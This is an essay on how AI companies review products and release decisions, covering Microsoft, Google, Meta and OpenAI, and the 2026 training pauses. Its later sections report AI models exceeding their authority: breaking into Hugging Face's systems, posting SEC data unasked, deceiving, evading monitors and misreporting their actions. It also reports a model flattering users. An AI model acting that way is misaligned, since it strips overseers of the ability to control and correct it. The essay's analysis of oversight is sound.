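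In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, a user advocate would speak for the one extra person in every 23 who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The other 22 might lose something they enjoy if the company made the chatbot less warm. An honest advocate would admit this to the decision-makers while still arguing for that one person.

Advocates have a harder decision when users want something that harms them. If advocates simply pass on users' wishes, they repeat the results of the A/B test. But if they can override those wishes in the name of users' "real" interests, they can justify almost anything, and users can't remove them from the role. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, all three groups preferred safety to autonomy when the two conflicted. This suggests that people accept some protection, but none of the four systems in the survey was a chatbot, and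 people might answer differently about a limit on their own chatbot use in the evening.

Under the FCA's guidance, a firm can add an extra step to a purchase if the step helps the customer and the firm can show evidence that it does. For example, a firm might make people watch a video about investment risks before they buy a high-risk product. The FCA also says that leaving a service should be at least as easy as buying it. By these standards, a company could add a reminder to take a break if it had evidence that reminders help, but its chatbot could not beg users to stay when they say goodbye.

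An advocate might have to represent a widower who talks to a chatbot every night and calls it the best part of his day. The company plans to make the chatbot less affectionate, and he opposes the change. He will never complain about his attachment, and he looks like an ideal customer in the usage figures. The advocate could start by having a researcher ask him, well before or after any conversation with the chatbot, whether he would like to cut down. If he has tried and failed, a limit he can set himself would serve his wishes. If he is content, sleeps well and still sees his friends, the advocate should probably defend his choice, even against colleagues who find it sad.

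He may also be content while his friendships fade, and then nobody can be very confident about what is best for him. The advocate could at least oppose a company target for how often he returns, and ask for any change to be gradual and announced in advance, since suddenly losing a companion might hurt him too.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old gets past an age check because he wants the adult version. His wish carries less weight than the widower's because the check exists to protect children like him. But he has other interests, including privacy and frank answers about his health. A stricter check would also shut out more adults, so the advocate represents users on both sides, as one would have in the dispute over OpenAI's adult mode.

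Some teenagers will always get past age checks. An advocate could ask the company to estimate how many do and to find out why, because a teenage version that refuses ordinary questions gives teenagers a reason to lie about their age. The advocate could also insist that crisis support work equally well in every version, so that a wrong guess about someone's age does less damage.

When the person at risk isn't a user, an advocate who took the title literally would represent the wrong person. Suppose a man asks an image generator to show a former colleague undressed and is satisfied with the result. She may have no account and may not know that the picture exists, so she won't appear in user research or write to customer support.

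A company can fix this by making the advocate responsible for everyone the product affects, with a complaint form that requires no account and someone who can act on complaints quickly. In her case the decision is easy. A politician who objects to a satirical cartoon also deserves a hearing, but shouldn't automatically win. An advocate for people in pictures would sometimes have to oppose the advocate for people who make them, so a large company might reasonably employ both.

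### Models from outside AI

Google once employed Tristan Harris as a design ethicist, concerned with how products compete for people's attention. An AI company could easily create a similar role, which would let someone raise such concerns while designers are still choosing what to build. But the role's influence would depend on persuasion, and designers would have a steady reason to resist if the company rewarded daily use.

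Some newspapers have employed a public editor, a journalist who investigates complaints about the paper's coverage and publishes the findings. Public editors generally can't order changes. Their power comes from publishing criticism that the editors would rather not print. They are closer to an ombudsman than to an advocate, but the right to publish would suit either role. A public editor can also hear from people the paper has written about, not only its readers, so a similar role at an AI company could help people who aren't users, such as someone depicted in a generated image. An AI company's public editor would need more access than a newspaper's, because harmful chatbot conversations, unlike published articles, are usually private.

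The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. To put the consumer's case directly to boards, the FCA expected each firm to have a champion on its board who would help the chair and chief executive raise the duty regularly and would challenge management on it. The champion had no veto. Linklaters' *No board champion, no problem* notes that this expectation appeared only in guidance, never in the rules.

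The FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024), a review of 180 firms, found that good reports showed the champion's positive influence. Firms wrote these reports themselves, and the review did not test whether firms with a champion treated customers better. About a month later, the FCA announced that it would stop expecting firms to have a champion. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA response to government call for regulators to support growth* (2025), the FCA listed the change among measures to reduce the regulatory burden, after the government had asked regulators to support growth. The FCA said that the duty should by then be well embedded in firms' management, and that firms could keep their champions if they wished. The change took effect on 27 February 2025.

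Members of Parliament objected the following month, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Siobhain McDonagh said that the role cost nothing and concentrated directors' minds. Her late sister had held it at the insurer Standard Life and read every document sent to consumers. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, replied that boards remained responsible and that some chairs wanted the whole board to take the duty seriously. McDonagh answered that if everybody is responsible, nobody is. Rathi said that some of the 42,000 firms might have boards of only two people, and that the FCA could not argue that the role was "absolutely essential".

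McDonagh's objection seems stronger for a large AI company, whose board can spare a member for the job. But the FCA kept the more important requirement, that boards review a report on customers' outcomes every year, including whether some groups fare worse than others, and agree what to do about it. Without such a duty, a champion at an AI company would have little basis for holding fellow directors to account.

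German works councils have much stronger powers. Employees elect the councils, which have a legal right to information, consultation and, on some matters, a binding say. An employer that wants to introduce technology capable of monitoring staff needs the council's agreement or a ruling from an arbitration panel. Deng and colleagues cite a study of German practitioners in which the tradition of such councils helped ethical frameworks become established in companies. When an employer buys an AI system for its staff, the employees are the users, so a works council can already act as their advocate.

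Electing an advocate would work less well for a consumer chatbot than at a factory. Factory workers share a workplace and know the candidates, while a chatbot's users are strangers to one another, and the most devoted users would be the most likely to vote. A paid panel of randomly chosen people would probably represent users better. It could include former users and people who have never had an account. If the panel also appointed the advocate, and only the panel could dismiss them, the advocate would no longer depend on the executives whose plans they oppose.

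## Product review before launch

An advocate for the widower or the fifteen-year-old needs a point at which someone has to listen, and at large companies this is often the product review. Reviewers handle far more cases than an ethics board could discuss. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Protti (2026), its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*.

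### The steps of a review

The review of the warmer chatbot would begin with a form in which the product team describes the feature, its intended users, the data it uses and the tests so far. The team has the power at this stage because reviewers rely mostly on what it tells them. Its description can be misleading even if the team believes it. For example, OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o in advance because it expected a fairly subtle change, and a team with that expectation would honestly have described the update as minor.

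The company then sorts the case by risk. A low-risk case gets a standard list of requirements, while a high-risk one goes to specialists. Whoever writes the sorting questions decides which cases specialists see, perhaps months before anyone has thought of the feature. If the question is whether the product gives medical advice, the warmer chatbot would be sorted as low-risk, but if it is whether the product holds personal conversations and remembers them, the chatbot would go to a specialist. Mistakes at this step are hard to correct later, because a human reviewer may never see a case sorted as low-risk.

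Next, reviewers read the test results, ask for more, and may bring in a red team, whose members try to make the product misbehave. The reviewers' power depends on their time and expertise, and on whether they can order their own tests. If the product team gives them a short A/B test and they have two days, they will probably discuss only that test.

The reviewers then set conditions, such as a month-long test, a limit on session length or a launch to adults only. Reviewers probably have the most influence at this stage, since a team in a hurry would often rather add a setting than argue about it. Conditions fail when nobody checks that they are met, or when they leave users to protect themselves. For example, small print telling lonely people not to rely on the chatbot might satisfy a condition without changing how they use it.

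Someone has to sign off on the launch, usually an executive responsible for the product. Having one person sign makes it clear who is accountable for the decision. Requiring signatures from legal, policy and engineering staff brings in more knowledge, but each person can assume that someone else checked the difficult part.

If the product manager refuses the month-long test, the reviewers can take the dispute to someone more senior, who is often responsible for growth as well as safety. But the launch schedule may not allow time for this. Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. Quarterly meetings are frequent enough for settling policy, but a dispute about a launch that is days away needs someone who can be reached quickly.

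After launch, control shifts to the people who monitor the product and can switch it off, but they can detect only what they record. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a second set of logs and found no evidence that anyone had done so. A company would have no log to search if it wanted to know whether its chatbot was replacing users' friendships.

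### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has a special review for its riskiest AI products. As Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains, a case qualifies if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could do any of three things:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when software decides who gets health care first;
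- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might;
- restrict human rights, as cameras in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

The word "misuse" matters, because a team can't avoid review by pointing out that it intends the product for something harmless.

Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and nearly a quarter of them, more than 450, came between July 2025 and June 2026. Of those, over 30% involved agents or similar systems, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. The company also runs a broader review of generative AI products and features, which covered nearly 2,500 cases in the same twelve months, up from about 1,300 in 2024. To handle this many cases, it has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then picks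 the requirements that apply.

According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the people who review sensitive uses include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and cybersecurity specialists. A panel of experts from elsewhere in the company helps with complex social questions. The reviewers set requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules. The two reports describe several products that changed before release.

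| Product | A main worry | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Voice, a chatbot that speaks | It could imitate a real person's voice | A filter blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer |
| Smart Impression, which drafts summaries for radiologists | A draft could mention something the radiologist never found | The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft |
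| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings | Outsiders could hide instructions in the text it reads | It asks before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already agreed |
| Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions | It could answer without knowing an important symptom | It asks follow-up questions, and the first release went only to selected American adults |

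Smart Impression is the clearest case of reviewers influencing a product, because Microsoft says the product team added the safeguards to meet their requirements. More than 100 radiologists then tried the feature on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. This could mean the drafts were good, or that some radiologists had stopped reading them closely. A requirement for human approval may become less effective as the product improves, since people check less carefully when they rarely find a mistake.

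It is harder to tell what the review achieved with Cowork. A product team might have added an approval step anyway, because few customers want software that sends emails without their approval. Microsoft also chose these examples itself, and all of them ended in a release, so they don't show what happens when a product team rejects a requirement.

Microsoft has refused to sell face recognition for some uses. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said it had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft had concluded that officers would stop and question innocent women and people from minorities too often, because the system had learned mostly from pictures of white men, according to The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019). It also refused to let a foreign city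 use the technology on cameras in public spaces, but was willing to supply an American prison, GeekWire reported. Microsoft was therefore judging each use separately, as a review of uses is meant to do, although it is unclear how much the reviewers contributed to these decisions.

In June 2020 Smith went further and said that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. IBM had withdrawn from the market earlier that week and Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*), so competitors' decisions probably influenced Microsoft too. Microsoft has since replaced case-by-case refusal with a standing rule that customers need its approval before they can use face recognition, with especially strict criteria for government agencies.

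A newer rule, Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy, would apply directly to the warmer chatbot. It covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them. It requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and sets limits meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled, with extra protection for young people. A reviewer who objected to a chatbot's talk of its "feelings" could cite this policy instead of persuading the product team from scratch. The reviewer would still need a way to measure entanglement, and Microsoft is only now discussing shared tests for such risks with outside groups.

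### Google's review under its AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and has issued yearly reports on its work since 2019, according to Google's *Responsible AI*. Its review procedures have changed several times since then, sometimes because of a scandal. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* says that after "a prominent researcher" left, evidently Timnit Gebru, the company revised its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent. The company also merged dozens of responsible AI teams into one organisation.

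In February 2025, Google dropped the commitments in its principles to avoid work on weapons and surveillance, as *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* reports. A flat ban makes it easier for a reviewer to object to a project, because they only have to show that it falls into the forbidden category. Without a ban, they have to argue that the project would do more harm than good, often against colleagues who know it better. But a flat ban can also rule out projects that most people would accept.

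Google now reviews models separately from the products built on them. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications go through the company's launch software, central risk reviews by experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. A council on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, sits above these reviews. It includes senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

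It makes sense to review the product as well as the model, because the same model can be harmless in a spreadsheet and risky as a companion. But a trait such as warmth could go unreviewed. Model reviewers may consider personality the product team's responsibility, while product reviewers may assume that the laboratory has already tested it.

### Meta's automated review

Until 2025, human reviewers carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. They checked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content, and an update could not go out to billions of users without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, citing current and former employees, that Meta's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission had required privacy reviews.

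NPR reporters Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

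Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking, but he thought automation could improve the process up to a point. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, also saw a benefit, because automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people checked the system.

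Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating decisions in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, which suggests that European law gave users there some protection.

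Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. In his account, people write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the system applies them. It sends anything it flags, or anything the rules don't cover, to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since people can write every rule and still never look at most of the products. The important question is whether the products that need a person's judgement reach a person.

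Suppose, for illustration, that 100 reviewers handle 20,000 cases a year, which gives each case about one working day. If software takes 90% of them, the reviewers can spend about eleven days on each of the remaining 2,000. The extra time is an advantage, and it could be a large one for difficult cases. Now suppose that 1% of the 18,000 automated cases, or 180, are serious ones that should have gone to a reviewer. An auditor who rechecks a random 2% of the automated decisions would see only three or four of them. Meta could catch more by checking a larger share of cases in risky areas, such as features for teenagers.

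The extra time also depends on keeping the reviewers. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Protti explained that technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). The cuts reportedly affected more than 100 people (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*).

By March 2026 Meta had replaced Privacy Review with a broader Risk Review, in which AI usually does the first review and experts check its work. The system fills in parts of the form, looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and suggests remedies. Protti writes that manual work should be "the fallback". Reviewing a feature this early is clearly better than reviewing it in the last week before launch. Software that reads the code may also describe a feature more accurately than a team that wants to avoid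 questions. Protti writes that "the results are clear", but gives no figures on how many risks the system finds or misses.

EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on who uses a product and in what setting. This seems too strong. Nahar and colleagues used a language model to suggest harms that data scientists had overlooked in their own projects, and models have improved since. EPIC's other objection, that automation can't make up for flawed company policies, is harder to answer. A system that checks products against the company's rules will approve whatever the rules allow. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

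### The chatbot rules that Meta's staff approved

That month, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

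Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He added that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, and admitted the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version of the document.

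Adults flirting with children is a very well-known danger, so it is hard to blame this on a missing test or an unforeseen harm. The rules also forbade chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, which shows that the people who wrote them had considered the subject in some detail and chosen where to draw a line. Meta itself could not defend their conclusion in public.

The length of the document may be part of the explanation. Someone who approves 200 pages may not have read every example, and a lawyer, a policy specialist and an engineer may each have concentrated on their own parts. The chief ethicist's approval therefore doesn't show that they read the passage and agreed with it. But signatures do little to protect children if people can approve text without reading it. A company could reduce this risk by assigning each sensitive chapter to a named person who signs only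 that chapter.

Pressure from above is another possible explanation. Common Dreams relays a Reuters report, based on two people's accounts, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. If the report is accurate, reviewers who wanted stricter rules would have been opposing the person at the top of the escalation chain. The report doesn't prove that anyone approved the passage because of him. The earlier drafts and the comments on them might settle the question, but they aren't public.

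A letter published by Senator Markey's office called it "inexplicable" that Meta had approved the rules, and urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. Meta made a narrower change, blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, The Decoder reported. The company acted only after a leak and questions from journalists. Having people approve the rules was clearly not enough to protect children.

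### The GPT‑4o update that passed its tests

The OpenAI update that made GPT‑4o flatter its users combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of its users and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance and the way a model can mirror its users. But the company's launch tests did not yet cover any of this. The expert testers who noticed a change were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody reported flattery as such.

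Launching on good test results, despite the testers' vague unease, was perhaps an understandable mistake. Outsiders don't know how often testers had disliked an update that then caused no trouble. If such false alarms came with every other update, the complaint was weak evidence of a problem, but if they were rare, someone should have stopped the launch or at least asked the testers exactly what bothered them.

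OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the staff monitoring it could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version. Monitoring worked quickly, but only after the public had the model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days meant a great many conversations.

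OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that someone must explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch. The company promised to act on testers' impressions even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

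OpenAI's promise about testers' impressions is the most important of these, because a new test for flattery won't detect other problems. It is also the hardest to keep, because a product manager can argue with a feeling, especially when a competitor has just released something better, and no rule sets how uneasy a tester must be to delay a launch. The best evidence that OpenAI keeps this promise would be a launch it delayed because testers had doubts, even though the figures were good.

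### Known risks and slow harms

Review tends to work best when the risk is specific, someone can test for it, and the fix leaves the product mostly intact. Two fixes at Microsoft met these conditions, and neither would have given a sales team reason to object. While testing its image generator MAI‑Image‑1, Microsoft found that it might draw children when a request only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would sometimes block innocent pictures. Phi‑4, a small Microsoft language model, guessed sensitive facts about speakers from their voices, such as their region of origin, in 27% of tests. Microsoft reports that adding an instruction not to do so cut this to 0.4%.

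Rare harms are much harder to find before launch. Suppose flattery leads one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about one such user, whose case would not show up in the averages. Among 500 million users there would be about 5,000. A larger test would expose more people to the harm and might still miss it, because the company would also have to measure the right thing. Reviewers can look for such cases more easily by writing test conversations in which a simulated user is already in trouble.

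Review usually ends at launch, so it can miss harms that develop slowly. The four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots showed that users' attachment can outlast their enthusiasm, which a two-day assessment could not have revealed. Reviewers could approve the warmer chatbot for a limited group for six weeks, after which it would return to its old personality unless someone renewed the approval. The product team would then have to show that users were doing well to keep the feature, whereas under an ordinary approval the reviewers have to prove harm to remove it.

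Expiring approvals would help least with products central to the company's strategy. Reviewers can refuse one police agency or set a radiology tool to be off by default without threatening the company's plans. But if the chief executive has told investors that AI companions are the future of the business, a second approval six weeks later is likely to be a formality unless the person who signs it can refuse without risking their job.

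## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

Reviewers have a rough idea of how people will use a chatbot that has been made warmer, but not of how they will use a frontier model, because the same model may write emails, answer medical questions and look for security flaws in a bank's software. Release reviewers therefore concentrate on the worst the model could do, either by itself or when used by a criminal.

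They also work from published rules. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous, what safeguards those abilities require, and who decides. Meta's rules for its chatbots, by contrast, became public only through a leak. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the promises in its framework if they can find out what the company did.

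### Which dangers count

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI chose dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. Emotional dependence on a warmer chatbot would probably not qualify, since it develops over weeks. OpenAI says it studies its models' effects on persuasion and emotional wellbeing outside this framework.

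Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger, and it also needs safeguards during development because it could do serious harm before release.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The company promises not to release a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it also judges what is acceptable. The new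 document refers readers to the old one for who decides about releases.

### Recommendation and decision at OpenAI

The process starts with automated tests that show whether a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff run them on a version that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results are unclear, staff can bring in human experts or outside laboratories. The Safety Advisory Group then receives one report on the results and another on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards.

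The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The framework makes this person responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". It also allows leadership to decide without the group, so that the group can't delay a launch by withholding its advice. The group's formal power is therefore slightly weaker than a guaranteed right to be consulted.

The group also has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. If a member recommends against an important launch, leadership can decline to reappoint them, which attracts less attention than a dismissal.

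The group has some leverage because OpenAI promises to document the group's recommendations and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrules the group has to expect that colleagues will find out. The company also promises to publish its reasoning when it deploys a major model.

The board of directors can reverse executives' decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Because the committee is part of the board, it has legal authority that the advisory group lacks. The committee gained the power to delay launches in September 2024, and *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* notes that Altman no longer sat on it. The board can use these powers only if it learns of a problem in time, and much of its information comes from the executives whose decisions it might reverse.

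The people who prepare the evidence have changed as well. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The formal decision rights stayed the same. But an advisory group depends on the reports it receives, and a reorganisation during a difficult release can easily make them worse.

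### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision with the board and with the trust that chooses some of its directors, but they did not need either body's consent. If both the chief executive and the officer must agree, the officer has something close to a veto, though an officer who works for the chief executive may hesitate to use it. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

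Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a dangerous level of ability could go to general release only after a corporate governance body accepted a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk was low enough. The Launch Review forum now approves Google DeepMind's models.

When one person decides, as at OpenAI, it is clearer who is to blame for a bad release than when a committee does. But that person's optimism can decide the release, while a committee's decision is less likely to depend on one person's mood. At all three companies, the people who decide work for the company that profits from the release.

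### The training pauses of 2026

Frontier models can now cause harm before anyone decides whether to release them. In July 2026 it emerged that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models. A release review could not have prevented this, because nobody had yet proposed releasing the model.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

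OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a more likely trigger for the pause than the safety framework, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical, but the framework's text requires adequate safeguards during development, which means a pause only if the safeguards aren't ready. The dates don't fit very well either, because a two-week pause that was over by 18 August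 must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The framework probably did more to keep the later work on Astra on hold.

OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In mid-August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still only promising a revision, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported.

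One rule from August gives ordinary staff more power to stop an activity than the advisory group has. Automated monitors now watch the most capable models during training and testing. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they send an urgent alert to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In a release decision, by contrast, the chief executive may accept the uncertainty and go ahead. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

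OpenAI paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

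*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic revealed this around the start of September. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its own 186-page report were followed. Both statements can be true, as the company may have needed a pause to put such safeguards in place. But outsiders can't easily check a pause, and they learned of this one from Anthropic itself.

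| 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July | First halt in development, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra |
| 18 August | It describes the two-week pause and new safeguards |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 3 September | It releases GPT‑6 Astra |
| Late September | It pauses training of its latest models again |
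| 28 September | It confirms that it won't release GPT‑6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | It releases GPT‑6.2 Astra |

### The decision on GPT‑6.1 Astra

OpenAI had mixed safety evidence when it released GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it set off about half as many alarms for more serious misbehaviour. But it was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, the working notes that a model produces before it answers. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI added monitoring for the release and published these weaknesses.

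OpenAI planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says researchers raised concerns during internal testing. On 28 September the Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed this the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to shelve the model, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than GPT‑6 Astra in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

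These two faults make each other worse. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes a colleague's files. The colleague can restore them that afternoon if the agent's report mentions the deletion, but if it mentions only the tidying, nobody may notice until the backup has expired. GPT‑6 Astra had already become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, where staff could once have hoped to find the truth, and its successor may well have had the same problem.

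Deception matters under the Preparedness Framework, although it is not one of the three dangers the framework tracks, because a company can justify releasing a dangerous model partly by showing "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". This is hard to show for a model that has Critical cyber abilities and deceives more than the last one. OpenAI had also promised, after the flattery episode of 2025, that deception could block a launch, and GPT‑6.1 Astra is the best-known case in which it did.

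Less is known about who made the decision. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation, and Altman or someone he had designated should have decided. It isn't publicly clear whether the group recommended against the release or whether the board's committee took part. The answer would affect what other companies can learn from the case. If executives wanted to launch and the researchers' evidence changed their minds, internal review worked as intended. But executives may have needed little persuading, because OpenAI had paused training only days earlier, with its agents in the news and federal agencies asking questions.

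Nobody has published a figure for what scrapping Astra 6.1 cost OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came just before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Those promises don't show how many customers left. OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT‑6 on the same base model, so it kept the most expensive part of its work.

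GPT‑6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI published two related documents in the same week. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards from training to release, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organisations will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. An outsider judging whether the delay achieved anything would want to see GPT‑6.2 Astra's results on the two evaluations that GPT‑6.1 failed, with the same tests and pass mark.

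### Short tests and missing reports

OpenAI has moved faster on other releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The framework it published that month relies more heavily on automated tests, partly to keep up with faster product development, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

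The reply has some merit, since a reviewer can learn more from a thousand automated tests run overnight than from a month of work by one tired expert. But automated tests find the problems their writers thought of, and an expert with only a few days will mostly repeat the obvious attacks.

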